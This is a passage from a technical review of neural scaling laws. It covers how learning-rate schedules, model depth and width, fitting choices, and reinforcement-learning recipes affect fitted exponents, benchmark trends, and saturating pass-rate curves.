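With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, model size and data reinforce each other, as they did in the measurements. The allocation exponent is still beta/(alpha+beta), because the N and D that minimize the sum in brackets also minimize any positive power of it, but the fitted alpha and beta are different.

The additive formula was accurate in the middle of the Farseer grid but wrong by several percent in the corners, where models had very little or very much data for their size. For training runs longer than those in the fit, the average prediction error fell from 1.98 to 0.88 percent on the Farseer grid and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent on the new grid. At a loss of 2.5 nats, an error of 1.98 percent is about 0.05 nats, more than five times the increase in loss on Fong's curve when the learning rate is wrong by a factor of 2.

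Videau and colleagues used Step Law to set the learning rate and batch size of their own runs, so that poor tuning would not affect the fits. If Step Law is less accurate at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, some runs at those ratios could still be mistuned. However, the two formulas fit the same losses, and the token-to-parameter ratios they recommend diverge by a factor of 100 at the compute of the largest current models. The measured optima followed the coupled formula more closely.

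This may explain part of the gap between the hull and parametric exponents in *Gemstones*. Most of its checkpoints come from models trained far past the compute-optimal point, and the parametric approach fits an additive formula to all of them. The hull fit uses only checkpoints on the lower edge and assumes no particular formula for the loss.

### Hyperparameter effects beside sampling and fitting effects

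The table compares how much the allocation exponent shifts with changes in training, sampling and fitting. For the training variants in *Gemstones*, shifts are relative to the checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens.

| Kind of change | Change | Shift in *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Half the learning rate, *Gemstones* | +0.014 (hull), −0.025 (parametric) |
| Training | Cooldown, *Gemstones* | +0.098 (hull, with coarser sampling), +0.001 (parametric) |
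| Training | Matched decay, Porian and colleagues | −0.03 |
| Training | Tuning at each model size, Porian and colleagues | −0.105 |
| Sampling | Only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens, *Gemstones* | +0.341 (hull), +0.055 (parametric) |
| Sampling | Five similar models from each suite | −0.065 (*Gemstones*), +0.100 (Chinchilla) |
| Sampling | Grid instead of fixed ratios, Kricheli and colleagues | +0.32 |
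| Fitting | Parametric fit instead of hull, *Gemstones* | +0.239 |
| Fitting | Letting the optimizer finish, Besiroglu and colleagues | +0.056 |

*Gemstones* is therefore stronger evidence of sensitivity to sampling and fitting than of sensitivity to hyperparameters. Its largest shifts come from the choice of checkpoints and fitting method. Halving the learning rate, its one clean hyperparameter change, moved *a* by no more than 0.025, but this is a mild test because it changes the rate by the same factor at every model size. Porian's tuning at each model size shifted the exponent by 0.105, well above the noise, so a hyperparameter choice that suits some sizes much better than others can change the exponent.

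Moderate differences in the recommended model size have little effect on the compute needed to reach a given loss. At Chinchilla's compute, the constant-rate hull law in *Gemstones* gives an optimal size of about 42 billion parameters, and the cooled-down law gives about 84 billion. By the Chinchilla formula, a model twice the optimal size needs only about 18 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

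Larger disagreements waste more compute. If the hull and parametric laws gave the same optimal model size at 10^21 operations, their exponents would make the sizes differ by a factor of 4.6 at Chinchilla's compute. A model 4.6 times too large would need about twice the compute to reach the same loss as one of the optimal size.

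## Theoretical results on shape and schedule

A change of 0.02 in a scaling exponent is hard to detect in training experiments because the fits are noisy. In a model simple enough to solve on paper, researchers can derive the exponent and prove whether it depends on model shape or learning-rate schedule. The proof relies on assumptions that may not hold in a transformer.

### A solvable model of training

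*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) studies a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, without AdamW's rescaling. The model learns one weight for each of a fixed set of input features, and a model of size N uses only the N strongest. The variance of the k-th feature falls as k^(−q), and its contribution to the target falls as k^(−r), with q and r both above 1 (the paper calls q b and r a). The labels contain random noise, and every training example is new.

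Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, had already derived the loss of essentially the same model under any schedule. They call the result a functional scaling law because its input is the whole schedule. At a fixed batch size, and up to constant factors, the loss above its irreducible level is

N^(−(r−1)) + S^(−s) + Σ_j η_j² × (1 + S − S_j)^(−(2−1/q)), with s = (r−1)/q

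Here η_j is the learning rate at step j, S_j is the sum of the rates up to that step, and S is the sum over the whole run. The first term is the part of the target carried by features the model lacks. The second is the part it has not yet learned. The third is noise, which each step adds in proportion to the square of its rate and later training gradually erases.

The multi-power law that Luo and colleagues fitted to language models becomes nearly the same as Li, Chen and colleagues' law after an integration by parts. Li, Chen and colleagues also fitted their law to language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, using runs whose learning rate dropped in two steps near the end. The fitted law accurately predicted the loss curves of cosine and cooldown schedules. They then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss for a 1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.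 The schedule they found kept the learning rate constant for a long phase, then decayed it to far below a tenth of its peak. The model trained with it outperformed the same model trained with three standard schedules.

### Why decay can change the exponent

Suppose the model is large enough for the first term to be negligible. With a constant rate over T steps, the remaining noise is proportional to the rate itself, S/T, so the excess loss is about

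S^(−s) + S/T

With a higher learning rate, the model learns more but more noise remains. The best rate makes the two terms equal, and the excess loss then falls as T^(−s/(1+s)).

A decaying schedule can reach the same S with less noise, because it takes its large steps early and has time to remove the noise from those steps. The least noise any schedule can achieve for a given S is about S^(1/q)/T. Balancing this against S^(−s) gives an excess loss that falls as T^(−(r−1)/r).

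This balance requires an average learning rate proportional to T^(q/r − 1). If r is greater than q, which Bordelon and Mori call the easy regime, the required rate shrinks as runs get longer, so training can use it. If r is less than q, the hard regime, more of the target lies in weak features, and the required rate would grow without limit. Training becomes unstable above some rate, so the sum S can grow only in proportion to T, and the excess loss falls as T^(−s).

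The best decaying schedule has a better exponent than the best constant learning rate in both regimes. Bordelon and Mori checked the formulas by numerically optimizing the schedule of a model with 500 features, and the fitted exponents agreed with the predicted ones.

| Regime | Exponent, best constant rate | Exponent, best decaying schedule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (r > q) | (r−1)/(r−1+q) | (r−1)/r | 0.56 and 0.71 for r = 3.5, q = 2 |
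| Hard (r < q) | (r−1)/(r−1+q) | (r−1)/q | 0.33 and 0.50 for r = 3.5, q = 5 |

In the easy regime, the best schedule lowers the learning rate from the first step as (1 − t/T)^(2q−1). In the hard regime, the best schedule holds the rate at the highest stable value, then lowers it along the same curve in a final phase, much like a cooldown. That phase's share of the run is proportional to T^(−(q−r)/(2q−1)). In the hard example, making the run 64 times longer halves the share.

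The optimizer can also affect the exponent. Bordelon and Mori found numerically that optimizing a momentum schedule together with the learning rate improved the exponent further in the hard regime, but they have no formula for this improvement.

### Which decays are fast enough

To get the best exponent, the learning rate has to fall faster than (1 − t/T)^(q−1) near the end of the run, and its peak has to scale correctly with the run's length. Any schedule that meets both conditions has the same exponent as the optimal schedule and differs only in the prefactor.

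Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved the same condition in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* and worked out what happens when a schedule doesn't meet it. If the learning rate falls as (1 − t/T)^p near the end of training, the noise is about S^(1/m)/T, where m is the smaller of q and p + 1. A small p therefore limits the benefit of decay. The table applies their formula to q = 5 and s = 0.8, a case on the border between the regimes. Their simulations with the cosine and the steepest curve followed the predicted exponents.

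| Schedule | Power p at the end | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.44 |
| Linear to zero | 1 | 0.62 |
| Cosine to zero | 2 | 0.71 |
| Power decay | 4.2 | 0.80 |

The form of the decay can change the exponent if q is large. Linear decay leaves the exponent unchanged for every target when q is below 2, and cosine decay does the same when q is below 3.

A schedule that ends at a tenth of its peak has p = 0, so in the long run it has the same exponent as a constant rate. It leaves only about a tenth as much noise at the end as a constant rate with the same peak, so the flattening appears late. Bergsma and colleagues saw this pattern in language models, where the advantage of decaying to zero over decaying to a tenth grew with tokens per parameter.

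Li, Wang and colleagues also considered schedules that depend on the step number but not on the length of the run, such as a learning rate that decays as a power of the step number. No such non-increasing schedule can have a better exponent than a constant rate, even if its peak is retuned for every run length. The rate falls either too early for the model to learn the target or too late to remove the noise. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar when they took the losses of short runs from intermediate points on one long cosine schedule.

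### Comparison with language models

The theory agrees in direction with Porian and colleagues, who found that cosine decay seemed to make the loss of language models fall faster with compute. The numbers can also be compared roughly. In the solvable model, the exponent for model size is r − 1. Setting it to Chinchilla's alpha of 0.339 gives r = 1.339, and the easy-regime formula then predicts a data exponent of 0.25 with full decay, not far from Chinchilla's 0.285. With a constant learning rate, it predicts between 0.20 and 0.25, depending on q. The match may be luck, since a transformer learns its own features and the solvable model's features are fixed.

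Tissue and colleagues' law gives constant and decayed runs the same exponent, which seems to contradict the theory, but it compares them at the same peak rate. In the solvable model, using the same constant rate for every run length leaves noise that never shrinks, and a fit would absorb this noise into the irreducible loss. The worse exponent appears when researchers lower the constant rate for each longer run, which is the best way to use a constant rate. Whether decay seems to change E or beta can therefore depend on how researchers tuned the peak rate.

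The theory predicts allocation less well. In the model, decay raises the data exponent and does not change the model-size exponent, so the allocation exponent *a* must rise. With r = 1.339, it rises to 0.43 from a starting value between 0.37 and 0.43, whereas Porian and colleagues measured a fall of 0.03. Real decay may also steepen the parameter term, since Tissue and colleagues found that annealing helps larger models more. The solvable model does not include this effect.

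Bordelon and Mori tested which regime real networks are in by checking whether the best peak learning rate changes with the length of the run. For an image classifier trained with SGD and a decaying rate, the best peak stayed about the same, as in the hard regime. For a GPT-2-style transformer with 125 million non-embedding parameters, trained with Adam, the best peak fell for longer runs even under a cosine schedule, as in the easy regime. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the link between task difficulty and the best schedule by training a network on the same images with either 100 labels or two. The harder task did best with decay over the last 40 percent of post-warmup steps, and the easier one with decay throughout those steps.

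If language modeling is in the easy regime, decay should start at once, yet long constant phases work well in practice. The two are compatible as far as exponents are concerned, because a cooldown over a fixed share of the run also reaches the best exponent if it ends steeply enough. The schedule that Luo and colleagues found by optimization ends roughly as (1 − x)^1.5, where x is the elapsed fraction of the decay. If 1.5 equals 2q − 1, then q is 1.25, and any ending with a power above 0.25 is steep enough. Linear and cosine decays both end with powers well above 0.25, which fits the very small differences between them in Bergsma and colleagues' runs.

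All these formulas hold only up to constant factors, so they cannot be used to calculate how many nats a schedule lowers the loss by. They also assume squared error and plain SGD, whereas language models use cross-entropy and usually AdamW.

### A bound from convex optimization

A different theory gives decay a smaller role. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, used a bound on the final loss of SGD that holds for any convex loss, meaning one with no separate valleys to get stuck in. With the best constant rate, the distance from the minimum loss is at most

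(R × G/√T) × √(1 + H)

where R is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, G limits the size of the gradients, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1), which grows like the logarithm of T. With a cooldown over a fixed share of the run, the logarithm disappears and the bound falls as 1/√T. The exponent is 1/2 in both cases.

The bound is R × G/√T times a factor that depends on the schedule. For a constant rate, the logarithm raises this factor from 3.3 at 10,000 steps to 3.9 at a million. The factor is about 2.2 at either length for a cooldown over the last fifth, and 2 for linear decay from the start. Fitting a power law to the constant-rate bound over this range would give an exponent of 0.46 instead of 0.50, so a logarithm can look like a small change in exponent on a log-log plot.

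The two theories differ because the convex bound covers the worst problem in a broad class, while the random-feature result relies on a known power-law spectrum. Learning-rate decay improves the exponent only when the problem has this kind of structure.

The bound nevertheless reproduces many details of language-model training. If the gradients don't shrink toward zero, it drops suddenly when a cooldown begins, as the measured loss does. It puts the best peak rate for a cosine schedule at about twice the best peak for a constant phase followed by a cooldown, close to the ratio Hägele and colleagues measured. It also predicts that decaying from the start is best when the peak is fully tuned, but that a shorter cooldown can be best when the peak is fixed. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose learning rates for extending the training of models with 124 million and 210 million parameters,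 which gave noticeably lower losses than keeping the rate unchanged. The loss of a transformer isn't convex and their experiments used AdamW, so no theorem guarantees this agreement.

### Depth up to the logarithm of width

The best-known theory of transformer shape concerns what a network can represent. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020) analyzes a stack of attention layers without the softmax, the normalization or the nonlinear step in the feed-forward blocks. It uses separation rank to measure how strongly such a network can link two halves of its input. Separation rank is the smallest number of terms needed to write the output as a sum of products, where each product multiplies a function of the first half by a function of the second. A rank of 1 means that the network cannot model any interaction between the two halves.

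Each simplified layer multiplies three copies of its input, one each for the query, the key and the value. Stacking L layers therefore multiplies about 3^L copies, and the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^L. At first, depth raises the rank far more effectively than width does, and a shallower network would need a width that grows double-exponentially to match a deeper one. But every layer passes its result through a vector of limited width, which limits how many combinations it can hold. Once L exceeds the base-3 logarithm of the width, the logarithm of the rank grows only in proportion to depth times width, so extra depth has no special advantage over extra width.

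Taken literally, the threshold is about 6 layers at a width of 768 and under 9 at GPT-3's width of 12,288. Real transformers benefit from many more. Levine and colleagues trained complete transformers with 6 to 48 layers and up to about 600 million parameters, and found the width at which each depth began to lose to the next one tested. The results closely followed

ln(width) = 5.04 + 0.0555 × depth

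The fitted relation between depth and width has the predicted form but a very different constant. Each doubling of width supports about 12 more layers in the experiments but only 0.6 in the theory. The theory therefore explains why useful depth might grow with the logarithm of width, but the practical recommendation comes from the fit.

By that fit, the smallest GPT-3 model should have had 23 layers instead of 12, and the largest 80 instead of 96. A model with a trillion parameters should have 95 layers and a width of about 30,000. The best aspect ratio would rise from 24 for the smallest GPT-3 model to more than 300 at a trillion parameters.

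The experiments also showed that extra depth at equal size made the loss worse in small models, which the theory had not predicted. Levine and colleagues treat this as a property of the shapes, but later work on parameterization suggests that a learning rate unsuited to deep, narrow networks could contribute.

Levine and colleagues disagree with Kaplan and colleagues' interpretation of their depth plot. They point out that models with up to six layers do benefit from depth in that plot, and that depth appears not to matter beyond six layers because a single curve pools all the deeper models. In Levine and colleagues' own runs, the performance of those deeper models also differed by depth once they were wide enough. Their theory does not predict how much this difference should change a scaling exponent, because separation rank measures what a network could compute, not the loss it reaches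 after training.

### Residual networks as ensembles

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth might matter little because deep transformers behave like ensembles of shallower ones. The idea comes from residual image networks. Each block adds its output to its input, so a signal can pass through the block or around it. A network of n blocks therefore has 2^n routes, nearly all of them shorter than the full depth. *On residual network depth* (2025) formalizes this idea as an explicit expansion, in which adding layers is mathematically analogous to adding experts to a mixture.

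An ensemble gives a definite prediction about depth. Suppose that L members each make a prediction and the network averages them. If A is the average squared error of one member and C is the average product of two different members' errors, the squared error of the ensemble is exactly

C + (A − C)/L

Averaging removes the errors that differ between members and leaves those they share. If A and C converge as the network grows, the loss from the errors that differ falls as 1/depth.

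Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested this against two alternatives. In a 410-million-parameter model from the Pythia family, the middle layers changed 99.6 percent of tokens by similar small amounts, and across the family these changes shrank roughly as 1/depth. This is evidence against the first alternative, that each layer adds a new level of abstraction, because simple tokens should then stop changing early. The second alternative was that the layers trace a smooth path in small steps, but the directions of neighboring updates were nearly unrelated, when they should have been similar.

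They then split the Chinchilla formula's parameter term in two and fitted it to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs:

L = E + c_w/width^0.98 + c_d/depth^1.2 + B/D^0.30

The depth exponent has an uncertainty of 0.3, so it is compatible with 1 but also with quite different values. In small networks trained to imitate a 128-layer network, the exponent was close to 1 when the imitated layers were unrelated. When those layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, it rose to 3 after full training. Liu and colleagues chose the split formula without deriving it and acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

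When both exponents equal 1, this formula matches the one in *Neural Scaling Universality*, and the optimal aspect ratio is constant. With the fitted exponents, the optimal ratio grows as N^0.065, which is only a 35 percent increase over a hundredfold range of model sizes. Ensemble averaging therefore supports the 2020 claim about exponents for model families that keep a fixed aspect ratio.

It does not support ignoring depth in general. Under the formula with both exponents equal to 1, the depth term is a third of the parameter term at the best ratio. If a researcher makes the models 100 times larger by adding only width, the depth term does not change. The parameter term then falls to 40 percent of its initial value, compared with 22 percent if the models keep the best ratio, and the apparent alpha over that range is 0.20 instead of 0.33.

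Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, asked why layers would act as an ensemble. They trained small attention networks to label a new input by either copying the label of the most similar example in the context or averaging the labels of the two most similar. Softmax attention can concentrate on the right examples, and a single softmax layer solved the copying task. On the averaging task, the reducible loss fell roughly as 1/depth for every data spectrum tested. Without the softmax, the depth exponent on the copying task depended on the spectrum, and the loss on the averaging task stopped improving after one or two layers.

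This is a reason for caution about theories that remove the softmax, including Levine and colleagues'. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the softmax, because the two kinds of network also differed in normalization and in which tokens they could update. The softmax network's output was also designed to be an average of its layers' separate predictions, so the ensemble formula is exact by design. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/depth scaling after relaxing some of these simplifications.

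In a trained transformer, later layers act on the output of earlier ones, so the layers' errors need not average out. A pure 1/depth law also implies that adding layers at a fixed width can never raise the loss. Fahim and Karim's 64-layer model did worse than a 32-layer model of about the same size, but it was also narrower, so this result is compatible with the law. Their broader finding that layers beyond a critical depth do harm conflicts with the law, unless poor tuning of the deep models caused it.

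## Trends in benchmark scores and in reinforcement learning

Kaplan and colleagues' claim is about pretraining loss, but developers mostly care how well a model performs tasks, often after further training. A setting that barely changes the loss can change a benchmark score a lot. In reinforcement learning, the fitted curve also has a ceiling, which can depend on the training recipe.

### Shape after fine-tuning

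In *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues pretrained over 200 configurations of T5, with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. T5 is a transformer with one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of particular tasks, and scored them on 17 tasks. Pretraining loss depended strongly on size and only weakly on shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had reported. The strong correlation with size largely disappeared for scores on SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks.

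The table compares two of T5's standard sizes with deeper alternatives.

| Model | Layers per stack | Parameters | Pretraining loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12 | 223M | 1.752 | 69.80 |
| Small, deepened | 24 | 193M | 1.783 | 71.11 |
| XL | 24 | 2.9B | 1.487 | 77.99 |
| Large, deepened | 36 | 1.1B | 1.564 | 79.34 |

In both pairs, the deeper model has fewer parameters and a higher pretraining loss but a better score. The deepened Large model also beats XL on the other two groups of tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation.

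Tay and colleagues accept that scores rise with size over a wide enough range, but they argue that developers usually compare models of similar size, and among those the model with the lower loss can score worse. This is evidence about rankings, since they did not fit an exponent to the scores. But they found that the same change of shape had different effects on small, medium and large models, and that the benefit of adding layers faded at a depth of around 32 to 36. An effect that varies with size could bend a fitted curve.

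*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) reports that fine-tuned accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, depended little on shape. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), deeper models generally did better on four tasks that require combining familiar words and structures in new ways, so the value of depth may depend on the task. In *Gemstones*, by contrast, benchmark scores ranked models of different depths in the same order as their losses did.

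### Thresholds, noise and averages

Scores can be more sensitive than loss because many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose an answer counts only if all 20 of its tokens are right, and the model's average loss on those tokens is 0.05 nats. The chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−20 × 0.05), or 37 percent. If a worse setting raises that loss to 0.08 nats, the chance falls to 20 percent. For a one-token answer, the same increase lowers the chance only from 95 to 92 percent.

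Benchmarks are also noisier, because they contain far fewer questions than a validation set contains tokens. On a 500-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Noise of this size can easily hide a 1-point gain from a better shape, or make one appear where there is none.

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any one task. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites Liu and others (2023), who showed that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging hides useful information in the losses on individual tokens. Its method replaces the usual fitted formula with a neural network that takes richer inputs than the average loss.

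Decaying the learning rate usually lowers pretraining loss, but it can worsen performance after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared pretraining runs that decayed the rate to zero, decayed it to a tenth of its peak, or kept it constant after warmup. The models trained without decay did better after fine-tuning on example answers. The peak rate was 0.0003, near the low end of the range that Bergsma and colleagues tested. Decay lowered loss least at that end of the range, so the ranking might change at higher rates.

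### How regular benchmark trends are

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on several text collections and tested on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39 percent), the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much, showed no trend or fell as models improved.

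They then compared 10 tasks that two research groups had both used, and found different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one group's setup and improved steadily in the other's. The setups differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

Changing the text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison between pretraining datasets. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models pretrained on RedPajama looked better on CoQA, a question-answering task, than models pretrained on C4. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

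None of these comparisons varied shape or schedule alone, so they do not show that either one altered a trend. The schedule may still have affected the trends, because some of the models were checkpoints from partway through training, before any learning-rate decay would have finished.

With a single recipe, the trends can be much more regular. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. At 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

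−log Q = A/C^alpha

where Q is the score, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is training compute. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6×10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2.0 points, although it reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Methods that first predict a loss and then convert it to a score had about three times the error of the direct law.

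The two studies are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used only one architecture and one schedule, and they warn that the exponents may depend on the recipe. They excluded scores within 5 points of chance from their fits.

Their formula also lacks an irreducible term, which makes its exponent easier to change. Suppose −log Q falls from 1.00 to 0.25 over a hundredfold increase in compute, giving an alpha of 0.30. A setting that adds 0.05 to −log Q at both ends lowers alpha to 0.27. In the Chinchilla formula, a constant penalty would raise only the irreducible term, E.

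Small models are also harder to tune. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) found that revealing scaling laws in fine-tuned performance takes careful tuning and repeated runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, which measured pretraining loss, the share of randomly chosen settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. Eight random tries would therefore find such a setting 48 percent of the time for the small model and 93 percent for the large one. The same amount of tuning leaves small models further from their best loss, which makes the fitted curve too steep.

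*Small-Scale Experiments* nevertheless defends comparing models by loss, provided that they share the same pretraining data. In its experiments, transformers with two placements of the normalization layers followed the same trend of accuracy against loss on several tasks. This does not contradict the T5 results, because the experiments varied normalization placement rather than depth and used tasks on which even tiny models show progress.

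### A saturating curve for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers often track the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with the curve

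R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute in GPU-hours and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. A and B here are unrelated to the Chinchilla constants with the same names.

When C is much larger than C_mid, the curve is approximately

R = A − D/C^B, with D = (A − R_0) × C_mid^B

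This is a power law with a limit. A is the limit, like E in a fit of pretraining loss, B is the exponent, and C_mid affects the prefactor. A choice that changes only what Khatri and colleagues call the "efficiency" of training can therefore still change the exponent.

A saturating curve was preferred to a plain power law because it gave steadier predictions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, both curves were fitted to the first half of the run, without the earliest points. The power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the saturating curve predicted 0.645, close to where the run levelled off.

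### Ceiling and speed

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing recipe choices, mostly on math problems. They estimated the ceiling's margin of error at 0.02 from three repeated runs. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer training objectives, CISPO and GSPO, had clearly higher ceilings than an older one, DAPO. Within DAPO, the ceiling depended on the clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. The methods for averaging the objective over answers and for normalizing rewards mainly affected speed.

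The table gives the fitted constants for four larger runs. The last two columns, calculated from those constants, show how much of its total gain each run had made.

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Gain made by 4,000 GPU-hours | Gain made by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 70% | 97% |
| Longer answers, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 12% | 66% |
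| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 15% | 66% |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 48% | 90% |

Longer answers and larger batches slow early progress but raise the final pass rate. A researcher who compared these runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would probably reject both changes.

In another test, Khatri and colleagues started from their finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time. The ceilings stayed within the margin of error, and the variants differed mainly in speed. Returning from CISPO to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stays the same, the run needs about 16 percent more compute to reach 90 percent of its gain. Higher precision, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the original recipe, made little difference in the finished one.

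Whether a choice changes the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. This may explain why *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision among the choices that affect speed. PipelineRL sends updated weights to the answer-generating processors without waiting for a whole batch to finish. Khatri and colleagues treat it mainly as a gain in speed in their main text, but they say in an appendix that it also changes the ceiling.

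Reinforcement learning can magnify small technical differences because the model produces its own training data. The processors that generate answers and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of these probabilities, which rounding errors can distort. Runs also tended to break down when 10 to 15 percent of answers exceeded the length limit. A low fitted ceiling may therefore reflect unstable training more than the method's limit.

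These experiments do not show whether model shape or learning-rate schedule changes scaling-law fits, because Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup and did not compare models of the same size but different shapes.

### Tests in 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves predict later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both the saturating curve and a straight line in log compute, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After step 200, a model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on math and some coding problems levelled off. Predictions were reliable on math benchmarks but much less so on coding and planning.

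Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model of training, that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range. A close fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise treats the ceiling as impossible to identify without very long runs, and fits a straight line in log compute instead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that the earliest points can disproportionately influence a saturating fit, and excluded all points before 100,000 answers had been generated.

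The direction of a trend can depend on how many attempts the model gets. On most of the math benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues tested, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, math training raised both shares, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

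*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that pretraining loss strongly predicted the one-attempt pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, more closely than it predicted performance before reinforcement learning. A change of shape or schedule that clearly lowers pretraining loss is therefore likely to improve results after reinforcement learning too. However, this correlation does not show that two models with equal losses but different schedules will respond equally well to reinforcement learning.

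Learning-rate rules also matter in reinforcement learning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compared rules for adjusting the learning rate to batch size and got the best results by raising the rate with the square root of the batch size. Under this rule, its rate of 10^(−6) for a batch of 1,024 answers becomes about 2.8×10^(−6) for 8,192. A constant rate slowed learning with large batches, and raising the rate in direct proportion to batch size made training unstable. A study that used one rate throughout would put its large-batch runs at a disadvantage. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best batch size and learning rate follow predictable power laws in training compute, so fitted rules like those for pretraining may also work for reinforcement learning.
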